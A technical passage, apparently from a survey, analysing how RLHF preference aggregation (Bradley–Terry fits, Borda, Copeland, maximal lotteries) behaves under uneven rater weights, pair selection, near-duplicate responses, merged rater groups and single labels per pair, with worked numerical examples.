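Some collectors deliberately treat raters differently. MultiPref, for instance, reserves half of its labels for experts, so the expected labels would change if one of these experts swapped preferences with a random member of the public. A developer may reasonably want expert opinion to count for more on a medical question, but the result then no longer estimates the population's win rate.

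### Weights and caps

Survey statisticians correct for unequal chances of selection with *inverse-probability weights*. If person i labels the pair x and y with probability q, that label gets a weight of 1/q. Person i then contributes q × 1/q = 1 vote on average, like everyone else. In the self-selection example, halving the weight of labels from people who prefer b restores the 55%.

When the collector assigns pairs at random, a rater who gives d labels is d times as likely to label any particular pair as a rater who gives one. Weighting each label by 1/d therefore gives every rater the same total weight. In a Bradley–Terry fit, this means multiplying each label's term in the log-likelihood by its weight. A simpler fix is to cap the number of labels each rater can contribute.

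Suppose people compare two language models, a and b, on many prompts. Of 100 raters who represent the population, ten give 100 labels each and choose model a 30% of the time. The other 90 give one label each and choose model a 58% of the time, so the average over people is 55%. The last three columns below show the equivalent number of independent labels for different values of r, the correlation between two labels from the same rater. These numbers assume all labels are equally variable.

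| Method | Weight of the ten prolific raters | Expected win rate of a | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label equally | 92% | 32% | 1,090 | 197 | 57 |
| Cap each rater at ten labels | 53% | 43% | 190 | 154 | 98 |
| Count every rater equally | 10% | 55% | 111 | 110 | 109 |

Counting raters equally discards about 90% of the information if a person's labels are uncorrelated. The loss shrinks quickly as that correlation, r, rises. Above r = 0.1, weighting raters equally gives the more precise estimate, because the extra labels from prolific raters mostly repeat the information in their earlier ones. The cap of ten removes only part of the bias and still gives the wrong majority here.

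Inverse-probability weights work only if the collector knows or can estimate the probabilities, and none of them is zero. In PRISM, people who didn't pick a model in the first turn never rate its later responses, so no weight can recover their opinion of those responses.

Correct weights restore the expected scores but not anonymity in distribution. For example, in a population of two, a collector might always ask the first person and ask the second with probability 1/3, giving the second person's label a weight of 3. If the first prefers a and the second prefers b, each option has an expected score of 1, but a wins with probability 2/3. If the two people swap preferences, b wins with probability 2/3.

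### The choice of pairs can choose the winner

A fixed schedule of comparisons may favour particular options. The collector can make the procedure neutral between options in distribution, as with anonymity, by randomly assigning options to roles in the schedule.

The clearest example is a population split evenly between a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. These preferences are symmetric across the three options, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward when every pair has equally many labels. But if a–b has more labels than the other two pairs, the fit ranks a first, c second and b last. Extra labels on b–c would put b first, and extra labels on c–a would put c first. With unlimited data, any imbalance in favour of one pair breaks the tie, however small.

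The frequencies matter because the fit cannot match every win rate. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that m options have m(m − 1)/2 win rates, but a Bradley–Terry model has only m − 1 free rewards. For 20 options, 19 rewards have to summarise 190 win rates. When the win rates conflict, maximum likelihood gives more weight to the pairs with more labels.

If the collector draws both options of each pair independently from one distribution μ, the effect has a simple form. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the fit then ranks options by a weighted Borda score,

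B(x) = Σ μ(y) · w(x,y), summing over all options y, with w(x,x) = ½.

In the running example, b scores higher than a exactly when μ(c) is above 10%, so how often c appears determines which of the other two wins.

### Majorities that the fit overrides

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives an example in which the pairs have unequal numbers of labels and the Bradley–Terry fit contradicts the majority. Option a beats each of b and c by 3 labels to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities give the ranking a > b > c, but the fitted rewards are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, so the fit ranks b first.

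The 11 labels on b–c only partly explain this result, because b would still come first if every pair had equally many labels, with an average win rate of 65% compared with 60% for a. The fit reverses the narrow majority for a over b to match the large majority for b over c more closely. Noothigattu and colleagues illustrate this by starting with one win for b over c and adding more. In the Bradley–Terry model, b ties with a at exactly four wins and overtakes it at five. But if b kept its win rate of 10/11 against c and that pair had less than about 48% as many labels as each of the others, a would come first.

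To see how common such conflicts are, Noothigattu and colleagues drew win rates for three options uniformly at random, always with majorities for a over b, a over c and b over c. The Bradley–Terry ranking differed from a > b > c in 16.6% of cases. When every pair is compared equally often, this ranking matches the Borda ranking, and the exact probability of a conflict is 1/6. In half of these conflicts the Condorcet winner, a, loses first place, and in the other half b and c swap places. Real preferences aren't uniformly random, so these figures don't estimate how often conflicts occur in real datasets.

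They also prove that adding a label that prefers x to y can only raise the fitted reward of x relative to every other option, and can only lower that of y. This *monotonicity* holds however uneven the pairs are. A rater therefore never harms an option by choosing it, although raters may have very different amounts of influence.

### Skewed and correlated pairs

Gölz and colleagues show how much average utility an uneven choice of pairs can cost. One of their constructions uses an option c that appears far more often than a or b. The following version has the same structure, again with β = 4.6:

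| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Option a beats b in about 70% of comparisons and has about four times b's average utility. But b beats c 5.9% of the time, while a beats c only 5.0% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers b to c. If c appears 100 times as often as a or b, most comparisons involving a or b are against c, so the fitted reward is higher for b than for a.

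This would be harmless if the developer could choose c, which has the highest reward and the highest utility. But if the language model hardly ever produces c and training must keep the model close to where it started, training can do little except shift probability between a and b, and RLHF shifts it to b. The exponential growth in RLHF's distortion comes from cases like this. NLHF compares only the policies that training can reach, so it would use the direct comparison of a with b. Its distortion bound holds for any choice of pairs.

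The damage can be worse if the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues construct a long chain of options in which each narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. The population has three equal groups, and everyone has a utility of 1/3 for the first option. At each step, the group that likes the current option most has a utility of 0 for the next one, while the other two groups each gain slightly less than half of what that group loses. Two moderate gains affect the win rate more than one large loss because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out for strong preferences.

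At β = 4.6, the first four options have average utilities of 0.333, 0.326, 0.308 and 0.270, and the second beats the first in 50.7% of comparisons. If nearly all labels compare neighbours in the chain, the fit ranks the last option first. That option's average utility approaches zero as the chain gets longer, so RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any β.

This exact chain is unlikely to appear in real data, but leaderboards do choose their pairs unevenly. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and they leave open whether this biases its rankings.

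A collector can remove the effect of how often each pair is compared by giving every pair the same total weight, which brings the fit back to the ordinary Borda ranking. But this adds noise, because pairs with few labels then count as much as the rest. If an option has 1,000 labels against each of 18 rivals and 10 against a nineteenth, its equally weighted average uses 18,010 labels but is only about as precise as an average of 3,060 evenly spread ones. Pairs with no labels cannot be reweighted.

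Maximal lotteries don't need this correction because they use each pair's win rate directly. However, in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that these lotteries are highly sensitive to differences in preferences and liable to favour models that do badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. In the running example, if the share of people who rank a first fell from 51% to 49%, the lottery would move all its probability from a to b. Khalaf and colleagues propose lotteries that maximise the worst-case win rate over plausible changes in the preference data.

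### Near-duplicate options

Copying an option has the same effect as showing it more often. This matters in RLHF because language models often write many versions of the same answer. Suppose the options in the running example include nine nearly identical versions of b, and every pair gets equally many labels. Option c is then one of 11 options, which is below the 10% threshold, so a comes first, whereas b would have won without the copies.

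In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a condition that rules this out. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and hardly changes any other reward. The definition assumes exact win rates, so it concerns the aggregation method rather than sampling error, and the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not satisfy it.

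Their repair gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. A comparison between two responses then counts in proportion to the product of their weights. They illustrate this with three responses at corners of a unit square, then add a fourth close to one of them:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
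| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two neighbours share roughly the weight that (1, 1) had alone, and the other weights change little. The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones if each person's rewards change gradually between similar responses. In the running example, the nine versions of b would share about the weight of one option, and b would win again.

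They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after they added near-duplicates. The weighted fit barely changed. They used one prompt, with simulated raters, and do not claim to know how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

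Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe that, with these weights, the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close. A representation that groups texts by style would give different weights from one that groups them by opinion. The method also gives equal importance to equal volumes of the space, whether or not people care about the responses there.

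Exact copies of an option don't affect maximal lotteries, but inexact copies can, however close they are. If 50.1% of people prefer a new version of option a to the original, and the two are otherwise identical, the new version takes all of the original's probability. A user would hardly notice the switch, since both versions give the same answer.

None of these methods removes the separate advantage that companies can gain by chance from entering copies of one model. To address this, Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores. With two identical copies, the company's best score is then always that of the copy it ranked first, because the other copy is brought down to the same score if it does better. The second copy therefore gives the company no extra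 chance at a high score. It can still slightly change the scores of other models, but Hays and colleagues prove that the most a company can gain from copies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes per pair.

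## If two groups of raters agree, will the merged data agree with them?

Many preference datasets combine several groups of raters. CoVal's participants live in 19 countries, and MultiPref mixes experts with crowdworkers. The reinforcement axiom requires that a response that wins in every group also win in the combined data, as most people would expect. Some voting rules violate this axiom even when everyone submits a complete ranking. Others satisfy it with complete rankings but not when the groups label different pairs.

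### Scoring rules and Condorcet rules

The full axiom also covers ties. If the two groups share any winners, the merged group's winners must be exactly those shared options.

Borda satisfies this condition, called reinforcement, because an option's points in the merged group are the sum of its points in the two groups, so an option with the most points in both has the most overall. The same argument works for plurality and every other positional scoring rule. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) cites Young's 1975 theorem that any rule for choosing winners that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement must be a positional scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties.

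Borda is also the only sensible positional scoring rule that pairwise labels can determine in general. Together, the two results mean that anyone who wants to choose a winner from pairwise labels, treat voters and options equally, and satisfy reinforcement has to use Borda.

Condorcet-consistent rules are therefore ruled out, and Young and Levenglick also give a short direct proof. One version of it uses nine voters in two groups. In group 1, two voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and two rank c > a > b. In group 2, two voters rank a > c > b and one ranks c > a > b.

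| | a against b | a against c | b against c | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 | none |
| Group 2 | 3–0 | 2–1 | 0–3 | a |
| Merged | 7–2 | 4–5 | 4–5 | c |

The rule must choose at least one option in group 1. Suppose it chooses a, alone or in a tie. It must also choose a in group 2, so reinforcement requires a to win in the merged group. But c is the Condorcet winner there. If the rule chooses b or c in group 1 instead, relabelling the options in group 2 produces the same contradiction.

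### Agreeing on a winner or on a ranking

The conflict disappears for rules that return rankings. For these rules, reinforcement requires only that if both groups produce the same *ranking*, the merged group produces it too. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences. Young and Levenglick prove that it is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies both reinforcement and a Condorcet condition for rankings. It satisfies reinforcement by the same argument as Borda, applied to rankings instead of options, because a ranking's total agreement with the merged group is the sum of its agreement with each group.

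In the nine-voter example, three rankings tie under Kemeny's rule in group 1 (a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b). Group 2 produces a > c > b, and the merged group produces c > a > b. The two groups have no ranking in common, so the ranking version of the axiom places no constraint on the merged ranking. But if a developer uses Kemeny's rule only to pick the top response, a ties for first in group 1 and wins in group 2, yet loses to c in the merged group.

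*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies a variant of Kemeny's rule that minimises the sum of *squared* distances to the voters' rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. This variant also satisfies reinforcement, for the same reason, but isn't Condorcet-consistent. In the running example (55% a > b > c, 45% b > c > a), Kemeny's rule returns the majority's ranking, while the squared rule returns b > a > c, which differs from each group's ranking by one pair.

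Single transferable vote also satisfies the axiom for rankings but not for winners. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) gives an example with two groups of 13 voters. In one group, six voters rank b first, four rank a first and three rank c first. Option c drops out, its votes go to a, and a wins 7–6. The other group is the same with b and c exchanged, so a wins there too. But in the merged group, a has eight first places while b and c have nine each, so a drops out first.

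### Reinforcement and finding the truth

Conitzer and Sandholm use reinforcement to test whether a rule can be a maximum likelihood estimator. Suppose there is one correct outcome and each vote is an independent, noisy observation of it. The probability of the merged votes is then the product of the probabilities of the two groups' votes, so an outcome that maximizes both of those probabilities also maximizes the probability of the merged votes. A rule that violates reinforcement when choosing winners therefore cannot be the maximum likelihood estimator of the winner under any such noise model, and the same holds for rankings. This rules out Copeland and maximin for both. Every positional scoring rule passes the test, because Conitzer and Sandholm can construct a noise model under which it is the maximum likelihood estimator.

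The same reasoning applies to the Bradley–Terry fit, a maximum likelihood estimator whose outcome is a complete set of rewards. If two groups produce identical rewards, the merged data produce those rewards too, however unevenly the groups cover the pairs. But two groups of real raters will hardly ever produce identical rewards. At best they will agree about which response comes first, and the argument does not show that the merged data will also put that response first.

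A rule can also be good at finding the truth without satisfying reinforcement. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, study this possibility using the Mallows model. This model assumes a true ranking, and the probability that a voter submits some other ranking is multiplied by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, for each pair that the two rankings order differently. Kemeny's rule returns the most likely true ranking. They instead choose the option most likely to be *first* in the true ranking, adding up the probabilities of all the rankings that put it there. They also analyse an estimator for a related model, due to Condorcet, in which the true order may contain cycles. Both estimators treat all possible truths as equally likely before seeing any votes.

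Both estimators satisfy anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity but violate reinforcement. The one for Condorcet's model has a simple formula. If m(x,y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, the probability that x is truly best is

∏ 1 / (1 + φ^m(x,y)), multiplying over all y other than x.

In the counterexample, one option is the sole winner in both groups but only ties in the merged group. A small change turns the tie into a defeat. The table gives the majorities in votes, with φ = 0.9 and an even split between c and d.

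| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| a over c | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| a over d | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| b over c | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| b over d | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Probability that a is best | 27% | 27% | 34% |
| Probability that b is best | 26% | 26% | 52% |

Group 1's votes leave real doubt about whether b is better than d, and group 2's votes leave the same doubt about whether b is better than c. The merged votes settle both questions in b's favour. Someone looking for a correct answer should welcome this change of winner, because the merged data contain more evidence than either group had. The objection has more force if the raters want different things, since then there is no correct answer for the extra votes to reveal.

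Azari Soufiani and colleagues also prove that both estimators and the Kemeny winner are statistically consistent when votes follow the Mallows model, meaning that the probability of choosing the truly best option approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. All three still violate reinforcement.

A method can also satisfy reinforcement but fail to find the population's Borda winner. Suppose a collector ranks options by wins minus losses, without dividing by the number of comparisons. These totals add up across groups, so the method satisfies reinforcement whichever pairs the groups label. But if the collector in the running example gathers 100 labels on a–b, 100 on a–c and only 10 on b–c, then on average a scores 20, b scores 0 and c scores −20. With a million times as many labels in the same proportions, a would still come first, although b is the population's Borda winner.

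### Merging groups that labelled different pairs

Dividing by the number of comparisons gives statistically consistent win rates within each group, but reinforcement then depends on how the groups cover the pairs. Let w₁(x,y) and w₂(x,y) be the win rates in the two groups, and let λ be the share of the labels on a pair that come from group 1. The merged win rate is λw₁(x,y) + (1 − λ)w₂(x,y). If λ is the same for every pair, averaging over an option's rivals gives

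B(x) = λB₁(x) + (1 − λ)B₂(x),

where B, B₁ and B₂ are the Borda averages in the merged data and in each group. An option that leads in both groups must then lead in the merged data, by a margin somewhere between its two leads.

If two groups have the same Borda winner, the merged group has that winner too. Borda scores are linear in the profile, so mixing two populations mixes their scores in the same proportions. The same is true of expected scores when each group's raters are sampled at random. The winners of three separate samples may still disagree unless there is a clear lead and enough labels in each, as in the earlier argument about axioms and sample size.

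If λ differs between pairs, the merged data can contradict both groups. In the following example, raters compare a with c and b with c, but never a with b. The last two columns show the Bradley–Terry rewards with c's reward set to 0.

| | a beats c | b beats c | Reward of a | Reward of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Group 2 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.41 | 0.00 |
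| Merged | 69 of 110 (63%) | 85 of 110 (77%) | 0.52 | 1.22 |

Option a has a higher win rate and a higher reward than b in each group, but b is higher on both in the merged data. Group 1 likes c less than group 2 does, so c is easier to beat in group 1. Group 1 supplied 91% of b's labels and 9% of a's, so most of b's comparisons with c came from the raters who like c less. The labels don't include the rater's group, so the reward model treats b's easier comparisons as evidence that b is better.

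Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Conitzer and Sandholm compare violations of reinforcement to a medical example of it, in which a treatment seems to help each of two groups of patients but seems harmful when researchers combine the data.

The reversal requires a large imbalance in this case. Both options do 30 points better against c in group 1 than in group 2, and a leads b by 10 points in each group. Option b therefore overtakes a only if group 1's share of b's labels exceeds its share of a's labels by more than 33.3 percentage points (10 divided by 30). The reversal would be easier if a's lead were smaller or the groups disagreed more about c. With a lead of one point, any difference above 3.3 percentage points would be enough.

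Direct comparisons between a and b would help, but perhaps not much. If a wins 60% of them in each group, the merged Bradley–Terry fit still puts b first until the two groups have supplied more than 80 such comparisons.

### Fixed group weights

The collector can prevent this reversal by estimating each group's win rates separately and combining them with the same group weights for every pair. With equal weights, a beats c 75% of the time and b beats c 65% of the time. Other fixed weights change both numbers but not the 10-point gap. The choice of weights affects the ranking only when the groups disagree, and the natural weights are then the groups' shares of the population.

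The developer can do the same in a Bradley–Terry fit by giving ten times the usual weight to each of group 1's ten labels on a–c and each of group 2's ten labels on b–c. The fitted rewards are then 1.10 for a and 0.62 for b.

The correction also adds noise. The gap between a's and b's win rates has a standard error of about 10 points with equal group weights, compared with about 6 for the uncorrected estimate, which gives the wrong answer. With so few labels, the corrected estimate would still put b first in about 15% of samples, even if the observed rates were exactly right.

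It is easier to collect balanced data from the start. In MultiPref, each pair gets as many labels from experts as from crowdworkers, so merging the two groups cannot cause a Simpson reversal. Assigning pairs at random, regardless of the rater's group, balances each group's share of the labels on average. The risk of a reversal is greater when a dataset grows in stages and new raters and new options are added together.

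### When balanced groups are not enough

When two datasets agree on an order, fixed weights ensure that a rule that averages win rates keeps that order in the merged data. Methods that fit rewards to an incomplete set of pairs behave differently, and *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) shows which of them keep the order.

One of these methods is *least squares*, which chooses rewards whose differences match the net win margins as closely as possible. The rewards q solve Lq = s, where s lists each option's wins minus losses and the matrix L depends only on how many comparisons each pair has. If two groups have the same number of comparisons on every pair, they share the same L, and the merged rewards are the average of the two groups' rewards, so they keep any order the groups agree on.

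The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't have this property, because rewards are a nonlinear function of win rates. In the next example, each group gives 100 labels on each of three pairs, which form a chain from a to c to d to b.

| | a beats c | c beats d | b beats d | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Reward of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99% | 50% | 98% | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0 | 0.00 |
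| Group 2 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0 | −4.60 |
| Merged | 77% | 74.5% | 98% | 1.21 | 2.82 | 0 | −1.07 |

Both groups put a first and cover the pairs identically, yet the merged fit puts b first by a wide margin. A win rate of 99% corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, but averaging it with 55% gives 77%, which corresponds to only 1.2. Each group had one such extreme win rate in a's favour, but on different pairs, so merging reduced both. The 98% win rate in b's favour was the same in both groups, so merging left it unchanged. Least squares on the merged data would still put a first.

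This kind of reversal needs at least four options and an uneven choice of pairs. If every pair has equally many labels, the Bradley–Terry order is the Borda order, so merging preserves any ranking the two groups share. Merging also preserves it if both groups draw the two options of each pair independently from the same distribution, because the fit then follows a weighted Borda score. Neither condition holds when reward models are trained on sparse and irregular data.

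Csató shows that developers would be mistaken to look for a method that satisfies reinforcement however the groups cover the pairs. Together with two basic properties, reinforcement in this full form implies that comparisons between other options can never affect the order of a and b, so the method would have to ignore how strong their opponents were. Of the six methods Csató tests, only wins minus losses satisfies reinforcement in full, and it ignores opponents' strength.

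In one of Csató's examples, least squares gives a reasonable result by violating this property. Two options tie in a set of six comparisons and again in a set of five. When the eleven comparisons are merged, one option moves ahead because it was compared more often with the stronger of their two common opponents. The Simpson reversal was not reasonable, because b's apparent strength came from asking a different group of people.

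### How large is a sufficiently large group?

Dai and Fleisig adapt reinforcement to reward models trained on a sample of the population. In their version, if *every* sufficiently large subset of voters would score response x above response y by more than some margin, the model for the whole population must do so too. They don't specify how large is sufficient.

Taken literally, the condition rules out almost nothing. The whole population is a large subset of itself, so the premise already contains the conclusion. Excluding the whole population does not help, because a random half of a very large population has practically the same profile as the whole, and any rule that depends only on the profile gives both the same scores. Copeland's rule therefore satisfies the condition, even though it violates the classical axiom.

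The subset size does determine how often the premise holds. Under Borda in the running example, b leads a in every subset that contains more than 82.5% of the population. At any smaller size, some subsets have at least two-thirds of their voters ranking a first, and b loses its lead in those. Under simple majority, a preference held by a share w of the population wins in every subset larger than 2(1 − w) of the population. A 55% majority therefore wins in all subsets above 90% of the population, and an 80% majority in all those above 40%. As the required size shrinks towards a single voter, the premise comes closer to requiring unanimity.

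If "sufficiently large" refers to a number of randomly chosen raters, no number is large enough to make every group agree. With complete rankings, b is the Borda winner in 99% of random groups of 100, but a group made up entirely of people who rank a first is always possible, however unlikely.

The condition doesn't prevent the Simpson reversal either. A subset with half of the raters from each group, along with their labels, also puts b first. The large subsets therefore disagree, so the condition imposes no requirement on the merged data.

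The classical axiom is more useful here because it needs only one division of the voters into groups that agree. A developer could fix the groups in advance, for example by country, estimate the winner in each, and check that the merged data give the same winner whenever the groups agree. How large each group must be is then an ordinary sample complexity question. With four options, a ten-point lead in average win rate and a 1% chance of error per country, the earlier formula for random pairs gives about 2,700 labels per country for a single prompt. CoVal has fewer than one rater per country on each prompt, so this check would have to pool many prompts.

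## Do majority and unanimity guarantees survive one label per pair?

Checking whether countries agree can take thousands of labels per prompt, but many datasets have only one label on each pair of responses. Xiao and colleagues prove that with exactly one label on every pair, the standard Bradley–Terry fit satisfies two majority axioms that it can violate when pairs have more labels. But the theorem is about majorities among the labels, and with one label per pair, each majority is one person's opinion. The option that most people prefer can therefore still lose, as it usually does in the running example.

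### Why the axioms hold for the labels

Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different raters may label different pairs, and one rater's labels may contradict each other. Under this assumption, they prove that the fit satisfies Condorcet consistency and *pairwise majority consistency*. Under the second axiom, if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, the rule must return that ranking.

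When all pairs have equally many labels, the fitted rewards rank options by their total win rates. With one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so an option's total is its number of wins. An option that beats all m − 1 rivals has the most wins, because each rival has lost at least once. If the labels form a complete ranking, the numbers of wins are m − 1, m − 2, ..., 0 from top to bottom, and the fitted rewards give the same ranking.

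If an option wins all of its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward grows, so no finite set of rewards maximizes it. This happens whenever the labels have a Condorcet winner, which is the case the theorem is about. A small penalty on large rewards solves this technical problem without changing the order. Ge and colleagues instead accept any ranking whose rewards can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit.

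### The same labels judged against the population

In the running example, 55% of people rank a > b > c and 45% rank b > c > a. Suppose three different people, drawn at random, label one pair each. The label on b–c always favours b, so the result depends on the other two labels.

| Labels | Probability | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b and c | 30.25% | a first |
| b beats a | 45% | b first |
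| a beats b, but c beats a | 24.75% | all three tie |

The fit satisfies Condorcet consistency at the data level in every row, because it ranks the labels' Condorcet winner first in the first two rows and the third row has no such winner. But the population's Condorcet winner, a, comes first in only 30.25% of samples.

If one random person labelled all three pairs, a would come first 55% of the time. Dividing the pairs among three people nearly halves its chances, because two different people must now prefer it. More generally, if a share p of the population ranks a > b > c and the rest rank b > c > a, the labels make a the Condorcet winner with probability p² and b with probability 1 − p. Option a is more likely to win than b only if p is above 61.8%. In a five-person example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue > red > green and two rank red > green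 > blue, so p is 60%. With one label per pair, blue would win 36% of the time and red 40%, even though a majority ranks blue first.

Unanimity fails in the third row. Everyone in the population prefers b to c, including the only rater who compared them, yet the fit gives b and c the same reward because each has one win. Xiao and colleagues also find that unanimity fails under their assumption, but they attribute the failure to raters who contradict themselves. Their example is a single rater whose three labels form a cycle. In the running example, every rater has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only because different raters compared different pairs.

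With a fourth option, d, the fit can even rank c above b. If b loses to a and d while c beats both, c has two wins and b has only one, against c. This could not happen if the same people labelled every pair. Anyone who prefers b to c and c to d also prefers b to d, so b would do at least as well as c against every rival.

Maximal lotteries have the same problem when different people label different pairs. In the cycle, they give each option a probability of 1/3, including c, which nobody in the population prefers to b.

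### Taking a majority vote on each pair

Xiao and colleagues also propose *Copeland RLHF*, a small change to reward modelling for datasets with several labels per pair. The developer takes a majority vote on each pair and enters only the result in the likelihood, rather than every label. Every win rate is then 0 or 1 again, and an option's win rates sum to the number of rivals it beats by majority, so the fit implements Copeland's rule. With one label per pair, Copeland RLHF is identical to standard RLHF.

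Copeland RLHF provably satisfies unanimity and the majority axioms when every voter ranks all the options. Unanimity holds because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and every option that y beats, so x has at least one more win than y. This argument works only if the same voters compare every pair. If a different group labels each pair, the groups' majorities can form a cycle, just as single labels can.

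The next table shows what happens in the running example when different random people label each pair.

| Labels per pair | a alone in first place: standard fit | a alone in first place: Copeland fit | b and c tie: standard fit | b and c tie: Copeland fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 19% | 35% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 71% | 0% | 13% |

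With more labels per pair, the standard fit becomes less likely to select the population's Condorcet winner. A single label doesn't show the size of a majority, but once the data reflect that b beats c by far more than a beats b, the fit puts b first. The Copeland fit improves slowly, because a majority of three raters prefers a to b only 57.5% of the time, and a majority of five only 59.3%.

The Copeland fit also violates unanimity more often here, because it treats a unanimous vote for b over c the same as a vote of three to two. The standard fit keeps the information that everyone prefers b to c, so b and c tie only if a wins every comparison with b and loses every comparison with c.

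Having the same people label every pair would help much more than adding a few labels. If three raters each label all three pairs, the total is still nine labels, but the Copeland fit ranks a first 57.5% of the time instead of 33% and always ranks b above c.

### What the theorem explains about RLHF

Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice although it violates so many axioms. They point out that a second label on every comparison would double the cost of annotation, so developers usually collect one. Some public datasets contain only two responses per prompt, which makes cycles impossible. But in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, labelers were given four to nine responses to rank, which produces 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Xiao and colleagues say they know of no requirement that these comparisons form a strict ranking, so they allow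 for cycles.

If labelers did rank the responses, as the InstructGPT description suggests, there would be no cycles within a prompt, and the theorem would hold trivially because each prompt would have a single voter and the fit would return that voter's ranking.

The theorem does establish that when each response has its own reward, the fitting step adds no majority violations, so any gap between the outcome and the population's majorities comes from who labelled which pair. The gap is small when people mostly agree. If 95% of the population prefers one of four responses to each of the others, that response wins all three of its labels 86% of the time, compared with 17% if the figure is 55%. But a response with 95% support would also be the Borda winner, so Condorcet consistency is not needed to explain why RLHF does well on such prompts.

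The assumption also becomes less realistic when a reward model generalises across prompts. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has one response in each of styles a, b and c, with one label per pair of responses. If the reward depends only on style, the model is trained on 1,000 labels for each pair of styles. If people's preferences over styles also match the running example, the model ranks b first on almost any such dataset, even though no pair of responses has more than one label.

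Xiao and colleagues are cautious about relying on the result. They call RLHF's agreement with the majority axioms "largely incidental" and attribute it to cost constraints. They also acknowledge that Copeland RLHF would need many more labelers and labels to make a difference.

They also argue that a language model should reproduce the spread of people's preferences instead of always giving one winning response. Under the strongest axiom they propose, the model in the running example would choose a 55% of the time and b 45%. They suggest approximating these probabilities by the share of people who rank each response first. But pairwise labels do not, in general, determine those shares, however many labels are collected.

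### How often the labels form a cycle

Condorcet consistency places no constraint on a dataset without a Condorcet winner, so the value of the guarantee depends on how often one exists. Suppose opinion is evenly split on every pair and a different person labels each one. Every combination of labels is then equally likely, which gives these probabilities:

| Responses | Labels | One response wins all its comparisons | The labels contain a cycle |
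|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.5% | over 99.99% |

With nine responses, the axiom would rarely apply to such labels. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) attributes this model to a 1973 paper by Blin and criticises it as unrealistic because it doesn't require each person's preferences to form a ranking. That objection is fair when the same people label every pair, but weaker when different people label them, because labels from different people need not fit a single ranking.

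Liu and colleagues instead assume that at least three labelers each rank all n responses. They first prove that, barring ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if there are no cycles. Then they prove that if all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

With three labelers, random rankings of three responses produce a cycle with probability 1/18. Among n responses there are about n/3 triples that don't overlap, and random rankings of separate triples are independent. The probability of no cycle is therefore at most about (17/18)^(n/3), which decreases exponentially with n. With 300 responses, that is 0.3%. The true probability is lower because the bound leaves out overlapping triples.

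Later papers describe the theorem differently. Xiao and colleagues write that the probability approaches 1 polynomially, but the theorem's bound is exponential. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) write that cycles become certain as the number of annotators grows, but the theorem's n is the number of responses. Adding annotators has a much weaker effect. With three responses and equally likely rankings, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three annotators to only 8.8% with infinitely many.

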